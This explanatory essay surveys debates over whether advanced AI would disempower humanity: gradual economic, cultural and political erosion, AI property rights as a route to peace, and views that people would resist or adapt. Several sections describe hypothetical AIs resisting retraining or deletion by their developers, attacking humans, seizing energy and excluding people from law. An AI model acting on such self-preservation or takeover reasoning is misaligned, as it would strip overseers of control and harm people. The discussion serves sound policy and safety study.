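2. People keep these systems on course through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit control, which comes from the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
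3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control will weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

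The first claim is only that these systems have served people on balance, as the long rise in population, wealth and life expectancy suggests. It is compatible with wars, pollution and a great deal of injustice.

Implicit control is the influence people have because those in power need their work or cooperation. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still needs them to work, so he has to pay them enough to eat, and they can strike if conditions become bad enough. They have this influence even if they can't vote and have never thought about politics. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers is in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook this kind of control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the most murderous regimes in history relied on people, which gave people some influence over them and meant that the regimes eventually collapsed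 if they failed to meet basic human needs.

Explicit control partly depends on implicit control. Customers influence what shops sell only if they have money, and most of them get it by working. A vote may count for more in a country where the voters could halt the economy. How much more is one of the main points in dispute. If elections and property rights work well regardless of people's economic importance, the third claim is much weaker.

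### The economy

Most people live on what they earn, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. Companies also need workers, so they and governments have a reason to invest in people's skills. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. AI could compete with people in almost every kind of mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

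Economists have a good reply to the simplest version of this worry. The amount of work in an economy is not fixed, and trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A barrister who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. People might likewise find work in an economy where AI did everything better.

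David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted this in principle in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He thought it would fail in practice because employing people involves costs besides their wages. Few businesses would want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that AI might eventually do a person's job for less than it costs to feed that person, and that waiting for a human could hold up everything else. Models of wages and capital give different answers about how far this would go.

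At first, people might not seem to be losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. For a while, then, people who use AI well would have the advantage. Duvenaud expects attitudes to change later, until putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation seems as irresponsible as handing the scalpel to a child. Investors would then see little point in paying to train people, who would fall even further behind AI.

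Whether this left people relatively or absolutely disempowered would depend on whether their investments or state payments still covered the necessities of life.

### Culture

Culture, meaning the ideas, customs and stories that people pass on, has so far needed human minds to carry it. This limits how harmful it can be, because a group with bad enough customs will shrink or lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and died out, though a crusade against them was a major cause. He thinks this limit has already weakened because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture, which leaves fewer rival groups to expose a bad idea.

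AI systems could weaken it further by developing ideas and norms largely among themselves. They could also change how people pick up ideas from one another. People already spend a lot of time talking to chatbots, so whoever controls how a popular one describes a controversial topic has a good chance of setting the standard answer. Duvenaud compares this with earlier fights over Wikipedia articles.

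In the relative case, human culture would end up like the Indigenous cultures mentioned earlier, thriving but marginal. In the absolute case, the dominant culture would no longer support human survival. Duvenaud imagines a culture where it is normal to think that keeping one "legacy human" alive wastes resources that could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic digital beings. In that culture, objecting might count as "speciesism" or even be illegal.

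The claim about culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Economists can measure wages and political scientists can count votes, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a culture serves the people who live in it. Harmful drift would therefore be hard to tell from ordinary cultural change, which older generations often dislike.

### The state

Citizens control governments explicitly by voting, and implicitly because governments need them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the civil service. Duvenaud thinks people overrate voting. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination produced the most growth.

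A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison is more useful without that claim. Saudi citizens are mostly well off but cannot vote their government out, so their situation resembles relative disempowerment.

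AI could also replace the people who enforce a government's orders. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and an automated force might not refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists gradual disempowerment among the dangers of military AI that arms control could address.

Governments might come to see their citizens as a nuisance. If most people lived on a basic income from the state, campaigning for a larger one would be their main way to get ahead, and they would have plenty of time for it. Duvenaud expects this to make politics so unstable that governments would look for ways to keep political power away from citizens. Countries that still gave people a real say would be at a disadvantage.

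In the relative case, citizens might still vote and receive excellent services, but their ministers would not understand the AI systems behind those services well enough to change them. In the absolute case, the state would stop protecting or feeding people who contributed nothing to it.

Duvenaud mentions North Korea to show how little control people can have over a government. The example also creates a problem for his argument, because the North Korean state depends on human workers and soldiers and still treats them terribly. Being needed therefore does not guarantee decent treatment. His argument requires only that people will not be treated decently unless they are needed, but this is harder to check against history because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

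### How losses in one system spread

When one of these systems goes wrong, people usually use another to correct it. Voters get governments to regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these defences together. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and persuasion, which gets them friendlier laws and more public support, and so more profit. A government that taxes those profits comes to depend on them. It may also use AI to influence what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to organise against the government or the companies.

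*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as evidence, saying they have radicalised political debate and shifted election results. Researchers still disagree about the size of those effects. The spiral could just as well start in the economy, where companies already have strong reasons to adopt AI.

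Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, explains how the losses could become permanent. In his account, public institutions react to whatever crisis is most visible. Each crisis uses up money and analysts that could have gone into preventing the next one, and experts on long-term risks give up and leave. Because human deliberation looks slow and expensive, the institutions hand more decisions to AI, and their staff get less practice at making them. Once the staff's skills fall below a certain level, rebuilding them costs more than the institutions can justify. By then the AI systems may also be applying outdated values. A system that learned its priorities in 2026 could still be using them to allocate budgets in 2050, with nobody able to challenge its decisions.

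How far such a spiral goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that a loss of influence in one system causes further losses elsewhere that are half as large, and that these cause others half as large again. An initial loss of 1 then grows to a total of 2. More generally, if each round of losses is $g$ times as large as the one before, the total is

$$1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } 0\le g<1$$

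With $g$ at 0.9 the total is 10, and with $g$ at 1 or above the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that $g$ is above zero. Permanent, global disempowerment would require either $g$ close to 1 or very large initial losses, and nobody has measured either. Some feedback also works in people's favour. For example, voters who still controlled their government could tax AI profits and share them out, which would preserve their power as customers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, questions the mechanisms behind them more broadly.

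### How one company loses control

Two hypothetical insurers, Harbour and Summit, each sell home insurance for $1,000 a year. Each policy costs them $950 to provide, which leaves a profit of $50. AI already makes the first decision on every claim, and $60 of the $950 pays for staff who check those decisions. The staff sometimes overturn a refusal that fits the rules but is plainly unfair.

Summit stops the checks. Its cost per policy falls to $890, so it can lower its price to $940 and still make $50. It also settles claims in an hour instead of three days. If Harbour keeps its price at $1,000, it loses customers. If it matches Summit's price and keeps its staff, it loses $10 on every policy. So Harbour drops human review too, even if its directors believe in it.

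Both companies are now back to a profit of $50. Their customers pay $60 less and get their money sooner, but nobody reads the unfair refusals. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment makes the general point that early adopters succeed, so their competitors copy them.

The next steps are easier for Harbour. It lets the AI set prices and then decide which regions to insure, because the AI does both better than the managers did. When the directors overrule the AI, the share price drops, because investors can see that its plan was better. A few years later the directors think about bringing back human review. It would now cost much more than $60 a policy, because the experienced staff have left and every other process in the company depends on getting an answer within the hour.

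The effects also spread beyond the two companies. The former claims staff spend less and pay less tax. The insurers ask the government to repeal a rule requiring a person to approve very large claims, and they can point to millions of satisfied customers. Throughout, the AI has settled claims quickly, cheaply and within the law, as its owners asked. It has never tried to gain power or avoid being switched off.

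This story doesn't yet show that people have lost control of anything important. Some customers might pay an extra $60 for a company that checks its refusals. The government could require every insurer to check them, and then checking wouldn't put Harbour at a disadvantage. For Kulveit and colleagues to be right, the same thing must happen in most industries, and the governments and voters who could stop it must be losing their own influence too.

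### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people and AI have over the economy, culture and politics to spot warning signs. They would limit AI's influence with rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on the revenue it generates, and social norms that favour human decisions. To strengthen human influence, they propose better democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent human interests and can compete with other AI. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would try to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values.

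They don't consider this a concrete plan for stopping the process, and they say nobody has one. In the insurance example, a rule requiring human review protects Harbour only from competitors that must also follow it, so it does little against a company abroad. Taxes on AI can replace lost wages, but they leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. For this reason, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

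*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, makes the proposals on monitoring and oversight more specific. It recommends tracking how many humans are in *decisive coalitions*, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. For example, if AI systems hold two seats on a nine-member committee that decides by majority vote, any five of the seven people can still pass a proposal. If AI systems hold five seats, the four people can't pass anything by themselves, even when they all agree. No single change of seat looks disastrous, so somebody has to keep count over many years. The paper also advises organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people, which means keeping staff who know how to make them.

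Sahoo proposes making government deliberately less efficient. The constitution would protect the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, so that no crisis could use them up. People would have to deliberate on some major decisions themselves, even if AI would decide better, because they lose the skill without practice. Capital controls and restrictions on corporate political speech would make it harder for trouble in the economy to spread to politics.

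In Sahoo's simulations, milder measures, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only delay the loss of human influence. Human institutions pass the point of no return in 25 to 35 years with these measures, instead of 15 to 20. The simulations assume the feedback he describes, so they can't show whether it exists. They do suggest that if it exists and is strong, an appeals procedure won't help for long, because people need time and expertise to use it and would be losing both.

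### Whether the argument needs misaligned AI

The argument holds, at least in principle, even without misaligned AI. Harbour's directors could order their AI to restore human review tomorrow, and it would obey. But competition would then make them lose money on every policy, and a better-aligned AI would not change that.

Duvenaud gives online video as a current example. Many viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and many producers know they are making it, but those who switch to something more worthwhile lose viewers. Even if every producer had a perfectly faithful AI, the market would still reward clickbait.

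Faithful AI could also warn people where things were heading, advise them on how to vote and help them reach agreements with one another. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let ordinary people have AI that is fully on their side, and allow them only what he calls "hobbled civilian versions". Governments have good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, but they might also stop it from organising an effective protest.

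In that case, however, the people who control the government's AI would gain the influence that everyone else lost. Humanity as a whole would still have a say, because some humans would be shaping the future. For all of humanity to lose its influence while AI still does what its owners want, competition has to constrain even the most powerful owners. This is plausible for insurers and for rival states that each fear falling behind, but much less so for a company or government with no serious rival, which could slow down without being overtaken.

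*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, includes a guess that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud himself thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment until much of the military runs without people and citizens have little connection to the state, followed by a coup or some other rapid loss of power. Estimates of the danger therefore depend heavily on how one classifies a coup that succeeds only because people had already lost most of their influence.

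## The view that law and trade would keep humans included

According to both the takeover argument and the gradual argument, people will lose their influence once AI no longer depends on them. Others think AIs with different goals from ours would still have good reasons to respect people's property and deal with them peacefully. In the same way, a baker and her landlord want different things but sign a lease because both benefit from it. On this view, people can live safely alongside such AIs as long as the AIs gain more from trading than from fighting.

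Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, have developed this view in the most detail. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), they propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

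### Why attacking pays under present law

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can retrain or delete it at will. The company has a strong reason to do so if the AI's goals differ even moderately from its own, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. A capable AI could foresee this and resist, as in MIRI's ball-and-hill example. The police and the government would then side with the company, so the AI has reason to see all three as threats.

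Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Either side would want its victory to be permanent, because a half-beaten opponent could strike back. The AIs' payoff comes first in each pair:

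| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1000 each, though they would have gotten 3000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

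The order of the payoffs matters here, not their exact size. The order follows from the assumptions that a winner gains what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys a lot, that attacking is better than only defending, and that a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. Other games are possible, including some in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

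Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable conditions. Suppose humans kept making the AIs work for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1500 and humans 3500. The AIs would prefer this to a war that gives them 1000, and humans would prefer it to the 3000 they get from leaving the AIs alone. This works because there is 5000 to divide. If there were only 3999, no split could give the AIs more than 1000 and humans more than 3000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, since humans give up something to honour it and get little in return.

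### How contracts change the payoffs

Trade can leave both sides better off. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. The seller ends up with 3 instead of 1, and the buyer gains 3 by getting goods worth 6 for 3. But without an enforceable contract, the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and the seller does best by taking the money and not delivering. Since both know this, they don't trade. A court solves this problem by making whoever breaks the contract pay for it.

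Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other. If all the judges are dead, Salib asked the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), "what court are you going to go to?" But humans and AIs could make small, ordinary trades, because if either side cheated, there would still be a court to hear the case. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes.

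In the model, each trade gives each side only 3, which looks like a poor alternative to 5000. But a side can attack only once, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5001. The payoffs then look like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5000 | over 5000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade. If it expects an attack, it still does best by attacking, because it then gets 1000 instead of nothing. So peace depends on what each side expects, and Salib and Goldstein think the law can shape those expectations. They favour granting the rights early, while people can still control AIs easily, partly because people would then be giving up some of the value of AIs' labour, which would make their promise more believable.

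The right to own property lets an AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from forcing it to work by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to privacy, or to improve or copy themselves, because each of these could quickly make them more dangerous. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, but they note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where those companies have no political rights.

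Filan wondered whether reputation could serve the same purpose, since few people would go to court over a small purchase. Salib agreed that ordinary commerce relies heavily on reputation, but he thought it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other often. It also works better when backed by law, since a good reputation is not much use to an AI whose owner can legally empty its account.

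The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out *discounting*, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were required. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

This is more than 5000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value next year's trade at least 80 percent as much as this year's. Thousands of trades a day would make this condition easy to meet. A serious risk that the other side will attack makes it harder to meet, because an attack might end trade.

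The model also requires that nobody knows in advance which trade will be the last. This condition might not hold if AIs could foresee when people would run out of useful things to sell.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people involved were much more evenly matched than humans and a very advanced AI might be.

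### Only for AIs of moderate power

The model covers only moderately powerful AIs. People can switch off a weak AI, so they don't need to bargain with it. A very strong AI could defeat humanity with almost no risk or losses, so it might have no reason to bargain with people. The authors write that humans would die whether or not they gave such an AI rights.

Proponents of this view think that many AIs smarter than people might still have something to fear from war or something to gain from trade. An AI would have nothing to fear from war only if it could win before people could destroy the factories and chips it wanted. It would have nothing to gain from trade only if it were better off without human help in every task.

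MIRI worries mainly about a superintelligence that passes both, and this model gives no reason to expect such a system to spare anyone. So the proposal's value depends partly on how long AIs would stay moderately powerful, and on whether people could use that time to prepare for stronger ones. Goldstein covers the causes of a possible war between humans and AIs in separate work.

### Barnett's peaceful route

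Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, applies the argument more broadly. He points out that an AI might do what someone wants either because it shares that person's values or because it gets something in return. The second is much easier to arrange. An AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more talented AI could earn more and buy more of them. It would have little reason to attempt a coup, because the coup might fail or somebody might discover it while the AI was still recruiting allies.

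Barnett doesn't think people would need to match AIs in strength. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of humanity, but most people don't worry that everyone else will rob them. Retired people can't defend their savings by force, but the law protects them, and others support the law because they need stable rules to make their own plans. Barnett expects AIs to want stable rules for the same reason, and to inherit many human legal traditions. People could then live on their investments and state benefits.

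The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks. Retired people can vote, many have children who care about them, and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. Barnett's partial answer is that AIs will become obsolete too, so an AI that helped to rob people because they were no longer useful would set a precedent for being robbed itself. But AIs could avoid this danger with a rule that protected obsolete AIs and not people.

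Barnett's argument also differs from Salib and Goldstein's on the value of human work. In their model, AIs might at first trade with people to get their land and machines. Once the AIs had bought what they wanted, people would need useful work to offer. Barnett thinks people could keep their place as owners even if their work were worth very little.

### How a person could still be worth hiring

Salib and Goldstein think AIs could gain by hiring people for the same reason that the barrister mentioned earlier gains by employing a slower typist. The reason is *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that a task is best left to whoever gives up the least by doing it.

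Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time either to do research worth $100 or to control a robot that services ten servers. Rosa, a technician, can service two servers in an hour or do research worth $1. The AI is a hundred times as good at research and five times as good at servicing. But if it services the ten servers itself, it gives up $100 worth of research, while Rosa would take five hours and give up only $5 worth. Both gain if the AI pays her anything between $5 and $100. If it pays her $60, she makes $12 an hour and the AI is $40 better off.

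Rosa is useful because the AI's computing time is scarce. The AI can copy itself, but each copy needs chips and electricity. If it lacks chips, hiring people makes sense, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it lacks energy, people compete with it, because they need energy too and use it less efficiently. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI might do best to take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would instead find new sources of energy, such as fusion, so that chips became the main constraint.

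### When the wage no longer covers food

Even if Rosa has a job, it may not pay enough to live on. Suppose chips become so plentiful that another hour of computing time produces only $5 worth of research. The AI now loses only $5 by servicing the ten servers itself, so it will pay Rosa at most $5 for five hours' work, or $1 an hour. Her own research would bring in only 5 cents an hour, so she still gains by taking the job. But if food and rent cost her $3 for every hour she works, she can't live on her pay.

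In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. He predicts that some work may be left to people, but that wages will move towards the value of the computing power needed to do that work.

Barnett himself makes this objection to comparative advantage in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He uses a standard model in which output depends on labour, capital and technology. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

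$$\text{wage}=aA\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of labour, $K$ the amount of capital and $A$ the level of technology, while $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly output depends on labour and capital. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.3, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts wages to a tenth of their old level. If capital grows a hundredfold too, wages fall to about 40 percent of their old level, because land and other scarce resources haven't grown. To bring wages back, technology would have to raise the output from the same labour and capital to about 2.5 times its old level.

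Barnett thinks technology might improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because it has physical limits. He put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because deaths made workers scarcer. AI workers might need far less than humans to keep going, so this limit would no longer protect people's pay.

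Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. For people who own nothing, being better off would depend on benefits or charity.

Low wages are a bigger problem for Salib and Goldstein, because the AI gains less from keeping the peace as Rosa's pay falls. When an hour of computing time was worth $100, losing her would have cost the AI up to $100 for every ten servers. Now it would cost at most $5. Salib and Goldstein expect the opposite trend, because more capable AIs would use their chips more productively and so gain more by leaving other work to people. They could be right if chips stay scarce, but AIs would have strong reason to make more of them.

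### Whether AIs could keep the law to themselves

AIs might also value law and property but leave people out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are unsure whether there would be many competing AIs, since one might get far ahead of the others, or several might jointly build a successor to pursue all their goals. Even if there were many, the AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds to check for dishonesty. People couldn't take part in such arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy AI design from one built to cheat them.

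Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would distrust one another for taking human property. They note that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It argues that nobody could predict exactly when or how the arrangement would end, but that the humans living there would very likely soon be in charge.

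The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), replies that taking people's property would make every AI's property less secure. He compares humans to the inhabitants of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in private and state wealth. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it all, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next. People who fear losing their property stop working and investing, as happened in Russia when the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this one works even if human labour is worthless.

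The argument requires more than one important AI, because a single dominant AI would have nobody to reassure. Salib and Goldstein's model could work with a single AI if that AI were only moderately powerful. Guive put the chance of one route to sudden dominance, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5 to 10 percent. AIs that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property rules either, but he doubts that they could, because the inner workings of neural networks are hard to understand and an AI that several parties built to enforce an agreement might contain a back door. A large gap in ability also doesn't always lead to theft. For example, Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his cart.

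Both of them live under the same legal system, though, and history is less comforting when people didn't share one. Guive discusses the American government's removal of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s. He says it hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. But the settlers kept trusting their own property deeds, because they could see that the broken rule protected the Cherokee and not them. AIs might similarly distinguish between rules that protect humans and rules that protect AIs.

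Guive thinks this line would matter less if many kinds of AI joined the human economy gradually and formed ties with particular people and companies. It would matter more if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, or if all AIs shared a grievance because people had denied them rights. This seems plausible. The line would be hardest to draw while most businesses still had both human and AI owners, because taking people's shares would disrupt businesses that AIs also owned. Drawing it would become easier as people's part in the economy shrank.

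### Whether lawful trade would leave people with little

AIs could also end up with most of the world's resources without breaking any laws. They could work day and night, live cheaply and invest almost everything they earned. They might then spend the money on more chips, weapons or political influence, until they no longer needed to trade.

Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but they reply that rights would make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control, or to very strong ones, which would win anyway. They argue that a moderately powerful AI would attack if it had no rights, so granting it rights would at worst delay the war. But they admit that after such a delay, people might face a much stronger enemy.

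To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not spend money on weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Rights would make these duties easier to enforce, because an AI with money can be fined. The fines would depend on how much the offence helped the AI gain power, since the offence might not yet have harmed anyone.

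The claim that rights would at worst delay a war depends on the first table, in which an AI without rights is sure to attack. A real AI might not attack, because its developers might have limited what it could do or trained it to object to violence. Giving such an AI the means to build up a fortune could create a new danger. The duties would help only if regulators could spot violations by AIs that might be better at accounting than the regulators.

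Some supporters accept that people would own only a small share of the economy. Salib compares people to South Korea, which became rich by trading with larger and richer economies. AIs might own almost everything, but the economy could be so large that people would still be very wealthy by today's standards. Barnett also thinks the future could be good for people even if most of it belonged to beings with other preferences. The size of the human share would depend partly on whether AIs earned better returns on their assets than people did.

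This would protect people from absolute disempowerment, but it could still leave them with little say over the future. South Korea has its own government, courts and army, so it can make its own decisions whatever its share of the world economy. People who shared a legal system with much richer AIs might not have that independence. If AIs owned most of the companies, power stations and laboratories, they could decide what to build and research, even without the vote.

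## The view that people would notice and resist

AIs would need time to acquire most of the world's companies and laboratories, and people could object in the meantime. Voters could tax AI companies, workers could strike and regulators could withdraw permits. Some critics of the gloomier scenarios think people would do enough of this, early enough, to stay in charge. Their argument holds even if AI does a lot of harm, as long as societies react before the harm becomes permanent.

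### Feedback that reduces the danger

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this case against gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses to add up until society collapses. Both describe feedback loops that make matters worse, but Jedlička says they leave out *negative feedback*, in which a problem provokes a reaction that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

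Negative feedback makes $g$ smaller in the sum used earlier. If strikes, court cases and new laws cut $g$ from 0.9 to 0.6, an initial loss of 1 grows to 2.5 instead of 10.

Jedlička expects some of this reaction to come from organised groups. Whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it, because people act on what they believe. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, writers' unions have bargained and gone on strike over AI, a few opponents have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt companies' training data. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

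Countries would also adopt AI differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Jedlička thinks the global, permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe assumes a more uniform rollout than is likely.

Jedlička adds a psychological reason to expect a backlash. According to *reactance* theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. An AI tutor or carer that seemed controlling might provoke this response. But some people would grow attached to their AI companions, and others would depend on AI companies for their jobs. He therefore imagines a conflict between human "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

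Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised resistance, but they do expect AI-assisted security forces to hold back a revolution, and they think people's power to resist comes largely from being needed. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička because the machines stayed. Workers later won much more through unions and the vote, when factories could not run without them. If AI could run the factories, a strike would be a much weaker threat.

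### The "social singularity"

A *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far or so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička's *social singularity* is a break in how society behaves because people expect a technological singularity, so it could come first. For example, voters who became convinced that a company would build superintelligence within two years might elect a government that closed the largest data centres, which would help to prevent what they had expected.

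Jedlička applies the term only to reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which excludes many protests and delays. Such a reaction could also go badly. A government might crush a revolt and be stronger for decades afterwards, or people might ignore accurate warnings.

The idea is hard to test because nobody can say when such a break would happen. Revolutions have often surprised even the people who took part in them. Jedlička also warns against taking too much comfort from past recoveries, since those societies never faced a technology smarter than people. He concludes only that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

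### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are confident for a different reason. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people will have time to adapt. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society through the same slow steps as earlier inventions. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

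Researchers first develop a capability, and companies turn it into a product. People then have to learn to use the product well, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Better AI doesn't remove these later obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are well known.

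They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors said they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. Since AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, they think each step of deployment gives people a chance to intervene. For instance, an AI that improved its own design still couldn't give itself permission to practise medicine. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They think people can do this without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that control doesn't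 look particularly hard.

The latest version of the view comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They now stress that institutions need serious reform. They regard alignment as only one of several defences, so they also want much more work on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

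### Which premises have held up

The claim about slow adoption has held up better than the claims about what AI can do. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That is one observer's impression, but driverless cars have also spread slowly. After years of development, Waymo, the leading American operator, serves only 15 metropolitan areas.

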